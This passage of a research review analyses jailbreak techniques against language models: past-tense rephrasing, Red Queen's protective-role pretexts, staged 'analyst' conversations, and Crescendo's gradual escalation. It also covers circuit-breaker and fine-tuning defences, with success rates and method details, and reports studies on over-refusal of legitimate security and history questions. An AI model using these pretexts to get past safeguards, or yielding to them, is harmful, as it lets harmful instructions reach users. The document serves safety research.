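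The measured success rate depends heavily on the judge. On GPT-4o it is 88% according to GPT-4, 73% according to the phrase rule and 65% according to Llama-3 70B. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using the stricter Llama judge cuts the rate by more than half. The ranking of models also depends on the judge. Phi-3-Mini is more vulnerable than Gemma 2 according to GPT-4, but less vulnerable according to Llama-3 70B. But every judge recorded a large increase from direct requests to past-tense ones on every model, so the main finding doesn't depend on the judge.

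### Why twenty attempts did not reach 100%

The 88% success rate for GPT-4o allows for 20 attempts per request. The first attempt succeeded on 57% of requests, which is a fairer comparison with the 1% for direct requests.

The first-attempt figure also makes a prediction. If every request had the same 57% chance on every attempt, and the attempts were independent, the success rate after 20 attempts would be

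1 − (1 − 0.57)^20 = 1 − 0.43^20 ≈ 99.999995%.

Three attempts would already give 92%. In fact 12 of the 100 requests survived all 20.

The attempts were probably independent, because each used a new wording and a newly sampled answer, so the requests must have differed in how likely they were to succeed. A request with even a 10% chance per attempt would fail all 20 attempts only about 12% of the time, so most of the 12 requests that never succeeded probably had a much lower chance than that. Of the other 88, 57 (about 65%) succeeded on the first attempt. A single success rate doesn't show this split between requests that succeed almost immediately and a few that hardly ever do.

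Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that, for most models, the attack was nearly perfect on malware, fraud and economic harm, and consistently weaker on harassment, disinformation and sexual content. They suggest that requests in the last three categories contain more conspicuous words, which are enough to trigger a refusal in any tense. The attack was also less effective on very specific requests, such as one for a poem glorifying a particular event. It worked best on requests for general knowledge. This makes sense, since a question about how people did something naturally leads to an explanation rather than a poem.

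### How much of the effect comes from the past tense?

Rewording a request in the past tense also turns a command into a question and makes someone other than the user the person acting. The user may also now be asking for an account of something instead of the thing itself. Any of these changes could weaken a refusal. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how the order of large and small requests affects refusals, finds that changing what the model has to deliver can remove the refusal.

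Future-tense questions are a partial control, because they also turn a command into a question about other people. On GPT-4o they reached a 61% success rate, so much of the increase over direct requests did not require the past tense. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet they reached only 5%, against 53% for past-tense questions, so the past tense seems to account for nearly all of the effect on that model. Past-tense questions generally succeeded more often than future-tense ones, but two of the three judges recorded the reverse for R2D2.

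The quality of this control depends on how closely the two sets of questions matched. Readers can't check this from the paper's appendix, which repeats the past-tense instructions where the future-tense ones should be, presumably a printing error given how different the results are. The experiment did not include a present-tense question about what other people do, such as "How do cooks make this sauce?", which would have been a better control.

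*PAST2HARM* (Mukhopadhyay, 2026), a later study of image generators, found that simply rewording a request in the past tense did little, while a fuller historical setting worked much better.

### Two explanations, and how to tell them apart

Andriushchenko and Flammarion offer two hypotheses about why the past tense works better than the future. The first is that refusal training data may include more harmful requests about the future or hypothetical events, so models learn to refuse those but not questions about the past. The second is that models may treat a question about the future as a sign of harmful plans and a question about the past as harmless history.

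They favour a training-data explanation for the wider failure and classify it as mismatched generalisation. They note that refusal training in English carries over fairly well to other languages. They guess that a model represents a concept similarly in different languages but has to represent different tenses differently, so a refusal learned in one tense does not automatically transfer to another. They did not measure these representations.

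To distinguish the two hypotheses, a developer could fine-tune several copies of one pretrained model on the same harmful topics with the same number of refusals, varying only the mix of tenses. If the data hypothesis is right, the gap in refusal rates between past-tense and future-tense requests should close when the tenses are balanced, and reverse when most of the training refusals are for past-tense requests. If the model learned from its pretraining text that history is harmless, some of the gap should remain even with balanced data.

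Researchers could also measure the model's internal signals for a prompt's harmfulness and for refusal. *HARC* (2026) measures the two separately. The DAN role-play prompt suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal intact, while PAIR, which repeatedly refines its prompts, suppressed the harmfulness signal instead. If past-tense questions lower the harmfulness signal, that would suggest the model mistakes them for harmless history. If only the refusal signal falls, the model has detected the harm but has not learned to refuse it in this form. This test is less decisive than the training experiment, because refusal data could shape both signals.

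### The value of historical questions

The second hypothesis describes behaviour that is partly reasonable. Historians, teachers, novelists and journalists need to know how people committed crimes, and so does anyone who studies old frauds to recognise new ones. Someone who asks about the past is probably less likely to be planning a crime than someone who asks for instructions. A model that refused every such question would be much less useful and would prevent very little harm, since so much of this history is in ordinary books.

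The tense of a question is weak evidence of why someone is asking, and almost no evidence of what the answer would let them do. A method from the 2020s works equally well whether the model describes it in the past or present tense. The level of detail usually matters more. A local historian may want to know that the founder put anchovies in her sauce and why this shocked the neighbours, but has little use for the weight in grams.

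This is a reason to judge the answer as well as the question. Andriushchenko and Flammarion similarly suggest, in discussing defences, that checking outputs with a detector seems easier than anticipating every possible wording of a request.

### Teaching a model to refuse in the past tense

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tried to fix the problem by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense questions, each paired with the same one-sentence refusal. They made the questions from half of the 100 harmful requests and tested the model on the other half. They mixed in ordinary conversations so that the model would not learn to refuse everything. Each version of the training data had the same number of refusals but a different number of ordinary conversations.

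| Share of refusals in the training data | Past-tense attack success (GPT-4 judge) | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

With 5% refusals, the attack stopped working on the test requests, but the model refused 22% of harmless requests on similar topics, up from 3%. With 2% refusals, it refused only 6% of the harmless requests, but the attack still succeeded on 24% of the test requests. The 2% version compares well with Llama 3 8B, which refused 19% of the harmless requests and had a 27% attack success rate.

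The repair generalised to requests that were not in the training data, which is encouraging, but the test was easy because the training and test requests came from the same benchmark and were reworded by the same method. With only 50 test requests, a result of 0% is also compatible with a true rate of several percent. The repair doesn't settle which hypothesis is right either, because adding past-tense refusals would help whether the data had lacked them or the model had wrongly treated history as harmless.

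Training on a single stock refusal may cause some of the over-refusal. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), researchers trained models on safety answers that gave reasons without an explicit refusal, then added the same cheerful thank-you to the start of every answer. The phrase has nothing to do with safety, yet the models trained with it refused more harmless requests. A fixed opening seems to become a cue for refusing. More varied refusals might therefore have reduced the over-refusal caused by the repair, though Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not try this. They expect more data to improve the balance.

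A larger gap in the evidence is that the over-refusal test used harmless requests matched by topic to the harmful ones, not honest questions about history. A model trained to refuse hundreds of questions about what people did in the past might well become worse at answering history students, and that is the side effect of this fix most worth measuring.

### Reasoning models gave less useful answers

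OpenAI's o1 models, released in 2024, write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI trained them to reason about its usage policies. Past-tense questions still succeeded on 84% of requests with o1-mini and 78% with o1-preview when GPT-4 judged the answers. When Llama-3 70B judged them, the rate was 50% for both models.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion caution that many of these answers did not meet OpenAI's own definition of a jailbreak. A model might explain in general terms how to write a certain kind of article without writing it, or leave out the details of a recipe. They conclude that reasoning made the o1 models' answers less informative but did not make the models refuse much more often. The headline success rate does not capture the safety gain from less informative answers.

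In successful attacks, the summary of the model's reasoning tended to describe the request as possibly harmful but then treat it as a historical matter, and the model went ahead. This fits the hypothesis that models regard the past as harmless, and it is about the most direct evidence the paper has for it, although a summary may not accurately record what caused the answer.

OpenAI had also placed an input filter in front of the o1 models. It blocked 78% of the direct requests on average, but only 27% of the past-tense ones. The researchers had not tried to get around this filter and had no access to it.

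### Do newer models still have the gap?

*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (Said and Sani, 2025), the fullest replication, tested three leading models of late 2025. Said and Sani wrote 60 requests based on crimes and deceptions familiar in Nigeria and put each into several time frames, in English and in Hausa. They collected one answer per prompt, so repeated attempts don't inflate the figures. Across both languages, the models gave unsafe answers to 60.0% of direct requests, 84.4% of past-tense ones and 42.8% of future-tense ones. The English results were as follows.

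| Target model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 38.3% | 83.3% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73.3% | 91.7% | 58.3% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 60.0% | 85.0% | 43.3% |

Many of the requests, such as those about cheating in exams and tampering with electricity meters, were milder than those in JailbreakBench, so the high rates for direct requests do not mean that models had become less safe since 2024. It is debatable whether a model should refuse to explain how students cheated five years ago, since an exam officer might need to know. The comparison between tenses is more informative than the absolute rates, and the past tense raised the unsafe share for all three models.

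In 2024, putting requests in the future tense raised success rates well above those for direct requests. In the newer test, it lowered them for Gemini and Claude and made almost no difference for GPT-5.1. The newer models may be more cautious about the future. But the 2024 models refused nearly all direct requests, so success rates had little room to fall, and each future-tense question was tried 20 times.

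Said and Sani used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge and had two people check 270 of the answers. The judge's labels matched the human labels 86.7% of the time, and most of its errors were harmful answers it missed. They conclude that models rely on a rule of thumb that history is harmless. The results fit this explanation, but they would look much the same if the training data contained too few past-tense refusals.

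The past-tense test has also become a routine check as part of garak, an open-source program that scans language models for weaknesses. AVID (2026), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, reports that Liquid AI's LFM2-24B-A2B refused 46 of 256 past-tense prompts in this scan. Another AVID report shows that it refused 103 of 256 future-tense prompts, so this model also refused past-tense prompts less often. Essential AI's rnj-1-instruct refused 39 of 256 past-tense prompts, according to AVID. All three figures come from a search for refusal phrases.

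For more recent leading models, the evidence is indirect. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) made roughly 50,000 attempts on each model with fixed methods of disguising a request, and succeeded in 0.17% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judges agreed that the answer was harmful. Simple single-message attacks had clearly become much harder on these models. However, a past-tense question is not disguised, and ordinary persuasion, which also uses plain language, succeeded more often than the disguises, at 3.00% on Opus 4.8 and 0.42% on Fable 5. Those rates are still low, so a change of tense is unlikely to work on these models as often as it did on GPT-4o.

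### From one question to a conversation

The experiment implies that a longer dialogue needs little preparation before it opens with history. If GPT-4o often answered harmful questions phrased in the past tense with no earlier conversation, it would presumably answer the much milder questions that TombRaider begins with.

The experiment also raises doubts about how much the conversation adds. Andriushchenko and Flammarion discuss Crescendo, a multi-turn attack by Russinovich and colleagues that asks several harmless questions before the harmful one. In one of Crescendo's published examples, the last question is in the past tense. Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue that this past-tense question is often crucial by itself and that the earlier turns may not always be necessary. To show that a conversation matters, researchers would therefore have to send the same historical question alone and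 compare the results. TombRaider's 98.9% on GPT-4o can't be compared directly with the 88% here, because the requests, the judges and the number of attempts all differ.

A single-message test also can't show how a model responds when the user returns to the present after getting a historical account, as TombRaider does from its third round. The past-tense gap may explain why the restaurant's assistant describes the founder's morning at the stove, but not why it then names a pepper that a cook could buy today. That question is in the present tense, and these models refused almost all harmful present-tense requests that had no earlier conversation.

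## Red Queen and the analyst questions: claimed jobs and plausible reasons

TombRaider uses history to make a dangerous question look respectable. Other attacks use a claimed role, such as police officer or crime analyst, and a reason that makes the request sound protective.

In *Red Queen* (2024, published in Findings of ACL 2025), Jiang, Aggarwal and colleagues built a large collection of such conversations. They first ran a small check of GPT-4o on 100 harmful actions. The model gave a definition in 96% of cases when asked what an action was, but always refused when asked how to do it. They concluded that the model refuses when it detects a harmful purpose, which suggests that a user with a better purpose might get an answer. The check is only suggestive, because definitions and instructions differ in content as well as in apparent purpose.

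### A user who wants to stop a crime

All the Red Queen conversations have the same plot. The user says that somebody else is planning a harmful act and asks for help preventing it. After the model gives some advice, the user asks for the answer it is meant to withhold, an example of the plan the other person might be following, supposedly to compare it with the evidence.

In the restaurant, a customer might tell the assistant that she is a food inspector and that a rival cook is about to sell a fake version of the founder's sauce. The assistant suggests whom to inform. She then asks what recipe the rival might be using, so she can check it against a jar she has seized, and the assistant writes out the family's recipe.

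Jiang and colleagues describe the weakness with a scenario S, a task T and a purpose that the model infers from them:

I_e = Infer(S, T)

The model answers if the stated purpose, I_e, is safe, written Safe(I_e) = 1. Here I_e is catching a fraud, which is safe. The customer's hidden purpose, I_i, is getting the recipe, but it doesn't affect the decision if the model fails to infer it.

Llama 3.1-70B wrote the stories. In five, the user has a job (police officer, detective, lawyer, teacher or priest), and in the other five, the user knows the suspect personally, for example as a friend or relative. Each story has versions with one, three, four and five turns, which makes 40 scenarios. Combining these with 1,400 harmful actions from 14 categories gives 56,000 dialogues. A quarter of the dialogues are therefore single messages, although the collection is called multi-turn.

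The target model received the whole dialogue at once, with its earlier replies already written for it, and wrote only the last answer. This makes the test easy to repeat, but the target appears to have cooperated in the earlier turns, whether or not it would have done so.

### Turns, roles and model size

The table gives success rates for six of the ten models.

| Target model | Direct request | One message | Three turns | Four turns | Five turns |
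|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.6% | 64.7% | 87.6% | 73.4% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.6% | 49.1% | 30.6% | 49.2% | 54.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.9% | 20.4% | 52.4% | 75.4% | 77.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.8% | 36.8% | 13.4% | 22.8% | 23.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.4% | 23.8% | 52.8% | 51.2% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.3% | 26.7% | 37.6% | 37.6% | 38.4% |

The two headline results, 87.6% for GPT-4o and 77.1% for Llama 3 70B, come from the conversation length that worked best on each model. The averages across all the multi-turn versions were 82.1% and 68.3%.

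The attack usually worked better with more turns, and five turns worked best on six of the ten models. But on three models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B, it succeeded more often when the whole story came in one message than when it took three turns. As a control, the researchers repeated the direct request over three turns, with an irrelevant stock reply after each one, and this succeeded on only 0.9% of requests to GPT-4o. The story clearly accounts for most of the effect on that model, while on Llama 3 70B the story mostly failed until it was spread over several turns. The control is a poor substitute for a conversation, though, because nothing develops from one turn to the next.

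Users who claimed to be police officers or detectives got the most harmful answers on every model. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to authority. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) gives some indirect support for this explanation. In its simulated conversations, models playing a lower-status person complied more often with unsafe requests from a higher-status one. But police officers also have an obvious reason to think about criminal plans, so their story may be more believable. Priests have authority too, yet Jiang and colleagues report that the priest's story worked as well as the police officer's only on Mixtral-8×22B. The lawyer and teacher stories often failed because the model wrote an analysis or a piece of fiction instead of a plan.

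On average, the multi-turn versions succeeded more often against the larger model in each family. Jiang and colleagues suggest that larger models follow the story better and are better at planning. Their manual checks support this, as some small models misunderstood the scenario and wrote meaningless plans. A low success rate can therefore reflect confusion rather than safety. The one-message version succeeded more often against the smaller model in both Llama families, which suggests that the smaller models struggled partly because they had to follow a story over several turns.

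The judge was Llama 3 70B with new scoring instructions, because older judges had often rated harmful plans as safe when they came with a warning. It agreed with human labels on 96% of 100 Red Queen answers and 87% of 300 JailbreakBench answers. In the JailbreakBench set, it wrongly flagged 18% of the harmless answers as harmful.

### Did the models misread the user?

Jiang and colleagues attribute their results to language models' weak theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want. Earlier tests had found that the models are poor at recognising unstated intentions.

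Newer work also finds that models respond less safely when a harmful aim is implied than when it is stated. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) hid harmful requests in long texts. When the request appeared in full, the models behaved safely in 95% of cases, even with 64,000 tokens of surrounding text. They were less reliable when they had to piece the aim together from scattered parts, even without distracting text. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) simulated users with delusions and found that models enabled more harm when the users were vague than when they were explicit.

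These studies make the explanation plausible, but Red Queen does not test it directly, because the researchers never asked a model what it thought the user wanted. A model might suspect the food inspector and still answer because its training to follow instructions outweighed its training to refuse. Even perfect skill at inferring intent might not help much here, since a dishonest inspector can write exactly what an honest one would, whereas the scattered pieces of a harmful request contain enough information to reveal its aim.

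### Why Ding and colleagues measured 61.6%

Ding and colleagues measured 61.6% for Red Queen on GPT-4o, 26 percentage points below the headline figure. Part of the gap comes from comparing an average with a best result. The difference from the multi-turn average of 82.1% is about 20 points.

The topics also differed, and Ding and colleagues have no Red Queen results for financial advice or legal opinion. But their scores for the other ten categories are all between 60.8% and 64.6%, so a different mix of those ten would hardly change the average.

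The judge is a more likely cause. Jiang and colleagues' judge checked for a plan that could help a criminal, or hints towards one. Ding and colleagues required real harm today, which could exclude vague or impractical plans.

How they ran the attack could matter just as much. They do not report which stories they used, how many turns each had, or whether GPT-4o wrote its own earlier replies. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o's rate ranged from 64.7% for the one-message stories to 100% for the five-turn police story on 50 AdvBench requests. The two teams may also have tested different versions of GPT-4o.

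Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi (2026), in *AVISE*, ran 25 Red Queen cases on nine open models, which now wrote all their own replies, and checked the answers by hand. With the original fixed messages, 19 of the 225 conversations (8%) produced a harmful answer. When a small language model adapted each later message to the tested model's last reply, 108 did (48%). (The paper's tables imply these percentages, but its text gives 7% and 47%.) Llama 3.3 70B gave no harmful answers with the fixed messages and 16 out of 25 with the adapted ones.

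A fixed message can stop making sense after an unexpected reply from the target, which probably explains much of the difference. But the helper model was also told to steer the target towards fictional instructions for the harmful act, so the adapted messages may have changed the pretext too. Even with adaptation, Nemotron 3 Super gave only two harmful answers and Qwen 3.5 only three.

Lempinen and colleagues also had an automatic judge. It flagged 60 answers to the fixed messages as harmful, but 44 of those were false alarms. Relying on it would have made the fixed attack seem about three times as successful as it was.

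### Training on the same stories

Jiang and colleagues also built a training dataset called Red Queen Guard. They took 20 successful attacks for each combination of the 40 scenarios and 14 categories, making 11,200 examples. The rejected answer in each example is a harmful plan from Llama 3.1 70B. The preferred answer comes from Llama 3.1 405B, which was told to treat the request as probably harmful and explain why it could not help. They then used direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred answers more likely relative to the rejected ones without a separate reward model.

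| Model | Attack success, before → after | Reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | Following instructions (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8% → 1.2% | 48.3 → 48.3 | 27.8 → 26.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 37.9% → 1.3% | 55.1 → 55.1 | 34.9 → 36.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 50.2% → 0.1% | 64.5 → 64.2 | 32.0 → 32.1 |

The largest loss in ordinary ability was only 1.8 points on AlpacaEval, for the smallest model, and the 70B model gained about as much. (The 19.8% in the first row matches the main experiment's result for Llama 3 8B, an older model, so one of the labels may be wrong.) The choice of data mattered a great deal. When the researchers mixed in a similar amount of HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human preferences, the attack still succeeded against the 70B model in 26.0% of cases. They suspect that the model learned conflicting lessons from the two datasets.

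The test dialogues were new, but they came from the same collection and used the same stories as the training dialogues, so a model could pass by learning to refuse those stories. The results therefore do not show that the models had learned to recognise concealed intent in general.

The evaluation also left out over-refusal, a serious gap for this defence because the preferred answers treat every user in these stories as a liar. A teacher who really fears that a pupil will hurt someone might say similar things, and neither MMLU-Pro nor AlpacaEval measures how the retrained model would respond to her.

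### The analyst questions

Kumarappan and Mujoo (2025), in *Automating Deception*, combine a claimed job with the move from the past to the present. They had GPT-5 produce 1,000 topics about illegal activities and put each into the same sequence of five messages. In the first three messages, the user asks what the activity is, what the penalties are, and what historical cases there have been. In the fourth, the user claims to have a job that involves a professional interest in the subject. In the last, the user repeats this claim and asks how someone could commit the crime undetected.

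In the restaurant version, the customer would first ask what a secret recipe is and how the law protects it, then ask about famous cases of recipe theft. Next she would say she is a food trade analyst, and finally she would ask how somebody could copy this sauce without the family noticing. Someone who read only that last message would still recognize the forbidden aim, which isn't true of the question about a substitute for the pepper.

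The researchers sent each final message twice, once after the first four turns and once alone. The target model wrote its own replies throughout, so the conversation history was real.

| Target model | Final request alone | After the conversation | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27.4% | 59.4% | +32.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.7% | 33.5% | +32.8 |
| GPT-5 | 28.9% | 43.9% | +15.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 11.6% | 24.1% | +12.5 |
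| GPT-5 nano | 11.8% | 14.4% | +2.6 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.1% | 1.7% | +1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3% | 0.2% | −1.1 |

With 1,000 requests per condition, chance could shift most of these figures by only about three points either way, so the conversation made a real difference for four of the five OpenAI models. This partly answers Andriushchenko and Flammarion's doubt about whether earlier turns are necessary. They were almost essential for GPT-4o mini, but GPT-4o and GPT-5 answered more than a quarter of the final requests without them.

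The comparison does not measure the effect of the claimed job, because the job appears in the final message in both conditions. Kumarappan and Mujoo report that police work and academic research were the most effective pretexts for illegal topics in their preliminary tests, but they give no figures. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the historical question from that of the other early turns; that would require removing one turn at a time.

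The judge for these requests, Gemini 1.5 Flash, was instructed to count any hint of practical help as a jailbreak. In the only successful example the paper prints in this category, GPT-4o mini gives general points about burglary that could appear in a home security leaflet. The judge agreed with human reviewers 98% of the time, but the error counts imply a sample of about 300 answers, of which only about 34 were real jailbreaks. The success rates are therefore better evidence of a change in the models' willingness to answer than of serious harm.

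A second set of 500 conversations tried to elicit offensive content. The user claimed no job and pretended to be confused about how anyone could hold an offensive view, then asked for an article defending it. The OpenAI models complied with 71% to 88% of the final requests even without the earlier turns. Including those turns raised the rate for three of the models and lowered it by 8 points for GPT-4o and 11 points for GPT-5 mini. These figures are less reliable because the judge counted any answer with quotation marks or double asterisks as a success. The researchers say their manual review found that this had no material effect on the overall trends.

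### Differences between model families

Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku almost never complied, with or without the preceding conversation. Age does not explain the difference, since Claude 3 Haiku came out in early 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025. Kumarappan and Mujoo suggest that Gemini's safety system evaluates each request independently of what came before it, but they observed only the outputs. In several cases a filter blocked the request before Gemini wrote anything, which they counted as a refusal, so some of the resistance comes from the service around the model.

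It may also be specific to this attack. Xu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent*, put harmful requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash in the past tense and recorded a 73% success rate. They used a different judge and different requests, but the contrast is large. A final message that openly asks how to avoid getting caught is probably much easier to recognise as harmful than a question about history.

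Kumarappan and Mujoo propose a defence called pretext stripping, in which the safety system judges the last message again without the earlier conversation. They did not test it, but their results suggest that it would stop nearly all the attacks on GPT-4o mini if the second check responded as the target model does without history. GPT-5, however, answered 28.9% of the final requests even without history. The check would also miss a harmless-looking last message, such as the question about the pepper.

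### The same words from an honest user

Real investigators, historians and novelists mention their jobs too, and nothing in a chat shows whether such a claim is true. Xu and colleagues point out that two users with opposite intentions can send identical text. No model, however capable, can then tell them apart using only the text.

Bayes' rule makes the point precisely. For a message x,

P(harm | x) = P(x | harm) P(harm) ÷ [P(x | harm) P(harm) + P(x | honest) P(honest)]

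If harmful and honest users are equally likely to write x, the formula reduces to P(harm), the share of users who are harmful before x is taken into account. A claimed job should lower the estimated probability of harm only if honest users are more likely than harmful ones to make the claim. Once attackers learn which claims work, they can copy them until that difference disappears.

Safety filters often accept such claims anyway. Xu and colleagues had eleven language models score requests for harmful intent before they reached the target model. On average, the filters let through 2% of requests disguised as computer code, 53% of those framed as material for safety training, and 75% of those in the past tense. In one case, GPT-5 took a past-tense question about extortion as a sign of academic interest. The models differed widely. GPT-4o let through 99% of the safety-training requests and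 GPT-5 only 8%, but GPT-5 still let through 73% of the past-tense ones.

Distrusting every stated reason would hurt the people who have good ones. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, studied 2,390 real requests from a student competition in defending computer networks. Models refused requests with security-sensitive words 2.72 times as often as neutral requests with the same meaning. They refused 43.8% of requests about making systems harder to attack. They also refused more often when users said they were authorized to do the work, and Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models treated the justification itself as a warning sign. A claimed job that helps an attacker get past one model can therefore make another model more likely to refuse an honest professional.

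Users also disagree about which requests a model should answer. Xu and colleagues showed 95 people seven requests with everyday reasons and explained the risks of answering and of refusing. About half favoured answering someone who wanted to recognise emotional manipulation, and 54% favoured answering someone who feared their parents had fallen for a scam. Only 13% favoured answering a question about how somebody had made a bomb in a school laboratory, and 10% would give a worried parent a list of pornographic sites to block. Two thirds said a model had refused a legitimate request of theirs. The sample is small, but the answers suggest that people weigh the possible harm as well as the reason.

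A model can do the same by comparing the stated reason with the help requested, without deciding whether the user is lying. Someone who wants to stop a crime needs to know the warning signs and whom to call, but does not need a plan that works. In some of the failed Red Queen attacks, the model did roughly this and gave a safety plan instead of the criminal one.

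## Crescendo inside the model: why the last answer looks harmless

Unlike Red Queen and the analyst questions, which give the model a respectable reason to answer, Crescendo, a multi-turn attack from Microsoft, gives none. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) describes it as a series of harmless-looking questions that start from a general topic and build on the model's replies, each asking for slightly more than the last. One published example starts from a historical war and stays in the past throughout. Several groups have since used Crescendo to study what happens inside a model during such a conversation.

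In the restaurant example, a Crescendo customer would ask what made the place famous, then for more about the second dish on the assistant's list, then how the founder used to make it. She never mentions a secret recipe. The assistant brings up the sauce, and she only refers to what it has already told her.

Russinovich and colleagues also automated the attack, using GPT-4 to write the questions for up to ten rounds. If the target refuses, the software deletes the refused question from the conversation and tries another wording, up to ten times. The target's conversation history therefore contains its cooperative answers but none of its refusals.

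On 50 requests from AdvBench, Crescendo's average success rate per run was 56.2% against GPT-4 and 82.6% against Gemini Pro, compared with 40.0% and 33.0% for PAIR. With ten runs per request, Crescendo succeeded at least once on 49 of the 50 requests with GPT-4 and on all 50 with Gemini Pro. GPT-4 also judged the results, and a second GPT-4 pass checked its verdicts.

### Leaving out a turn

Russinovich and colleagues used a mild example to test whether the early turns matter, in which Llama 2 70B writes a paragraph that contains a swear word. The first message asks about the history of swearing in English, the second asks about the history of one word, and the third asks for a paragraph that uses "it". The researchers measured how likely the model was to begin its answer with "Sure" rather than "I", which usually opens a refusal, instead of grading full answers.

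| Messages sent | Chance of compliance with the last one |
|---|---|
| Second only | 36.2% |
| First and second | 99.99% |
| Second and third | 17.3% |
| All three | 99.9% |
| All three, but the last one names the word | Under 1% |

The opening question about history is harmless, but without it the model would probably have refused both later requests.

The last row is harder to explain by conversation history alone, because the earlier turns were the same as in the row above and only the pronoun changed. Russinovich and colleagues take this as evidence that an attacker does better by relying on the model's output than by stating the task. The result also fits the simpler idea that certain words trigger a refusal and "it" is not one of them. In TombRaider's ablation, models also refused more often when the questions stopped referring to earlier answers.

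In a further test, the researchers added the model's previous reply one sentence at a time. The chance of compliance generally rose with each sentence, except for one in which the model had noted that the word is controversial. It still reached 100% when they left out the most influential sentence. These results come from a single conversation with one model, and a reply's first word is only a rough guide to what follows.

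### Representations, probes and circuit breakers

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an internal representation, and each layer updates the list based on the preceding tokens. In Llama 3 8B, each list has 4,096 numbers. The same word gets a different representation after different text, which is how a model can tell a river bank from a savings bank.

A probe is a small classifier that reads these numbers and predicts something about the text, such as whether it is harmful. Researchers train it on labelled examples without changing the model.

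Circuit breakers do change the model. Refusal training teaches a model what to write when it meets a bad request, but Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, tried to disrupt the internal state that produces a harmful answer, whatever the request looked like. They keep a frozen copy of the original model and train a second copy on harmful answers. If R_old is the frozen model's representation of such an answer and R_new is the new model's, training lowers the rerouting loss

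L_reroute = max(0, cos(R_old, R_new))

The cosine is 1 when the two representations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Training therefore turns the new representation away from the old one until they are at right angles, and the maximum stops it from turning further. The model then usually can't continue the harmful answer and may produce gibberish.

A second loss protects ordinary behaviour. For harmless text, it measures the distance between the old and new representations and keeps it small:

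L_retain = ‖R_old − R_new‖

At the start of training all the weight is on rerouting, and by the end the two losses count equally.

On Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers cut the average attack success rate from 38.1% to 3.8%. That average covers the unaltered requests and nine kinds of attack, none of which the researchers had used in training. General ability barely changed, although the model refused 6.2% of harmless requests from real chats, up from 2.2%. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) soon reported a 100% success rate from directly optimising the numbers that represent the input. That requires access to the model's parameters, which attackers in a chat usually don't have. Zou and colleagues had limited their claim to single-turn conversations.

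### Crescendo against circuit breakers

In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) ran automated Crescendo attacks on the same two models, Llama 3 8B with and without circuit breakers. They chose ten harmful goals and planned 20 runs for each, with up to ten turns and ten retries per run. Crescendo succeeded in 64.2% of runs without circuit breakers and 54.2% with them. Circuit breakers had reduced successful attacks by about nine tenths in the single-turn tests, but reduced them by less than a sixth here.

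The 54.2% and the 3.8% come from different requests and different judges, so it is fairer to compare the two Crescendo figures. That difference is also uncertain. With 20 runs per goal, every rate should be a multiple of 5%, but most are not. One goal has a rate of 7.1%, which would fit one success in 14. Some runs must be missing from the count, and the paper does not explain why. Even with the full 200 runs per model, chance alone could produce a gap of nearly ten points, so the circuit breakers may have helped a little or hardly at all.

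Their effect also varied widely by goal. On one goal the success rate fell from 55.6% to 7.1%, and on another it rose from 52.9% to 62.5%.

Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their automatic judge did not always apply their definition of a jailbreak, so for the closer study they carried out five successful attacks by hand and checked the answers themselves.

### The same answer after more or fewer turns

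For each of the five conversations, the researchers kept the final harmful answer word for word and changed what came before it. They then read the model's representations of the answer's tokens.

The researchers trained a probe for each model to interpret its internal representations. They used 2,400 harmful request-and-answer pairs from the circuit breakers' training data and 2,400 harmless pairs from the data that protects ordinary behaviour. On held-out examples, the probes were right 99.7% of the time for the original model and 99.9% for the hardened one. The researchers could then count how many tokens of the final Crescendo answer the probe labelled as harmful.

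Suppose a conversation has n turns and the model reads only the last k of them. With k = 1, it reads the last question and the answer. With k = n, it reads everything. In the restaurant example, the fixed answer might be "Use two spoonfuls of ancho, after the anchovies." The model would read that answer three times, first with only the question about a substitute pepper, then with the account of the founder's morning at the stove added, and finally with the whole conversation.

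As k grew, the probes generally labelled fewer tokens as harmful in both models. The sharpest drop usually came between one turn and two. The exception was a conversation about firearms, which Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect was unlike the harmful examples in the training data. When they replaced the conversation with the plain harmful request, the share of tokens labelled as harmful rose considerably in every case.

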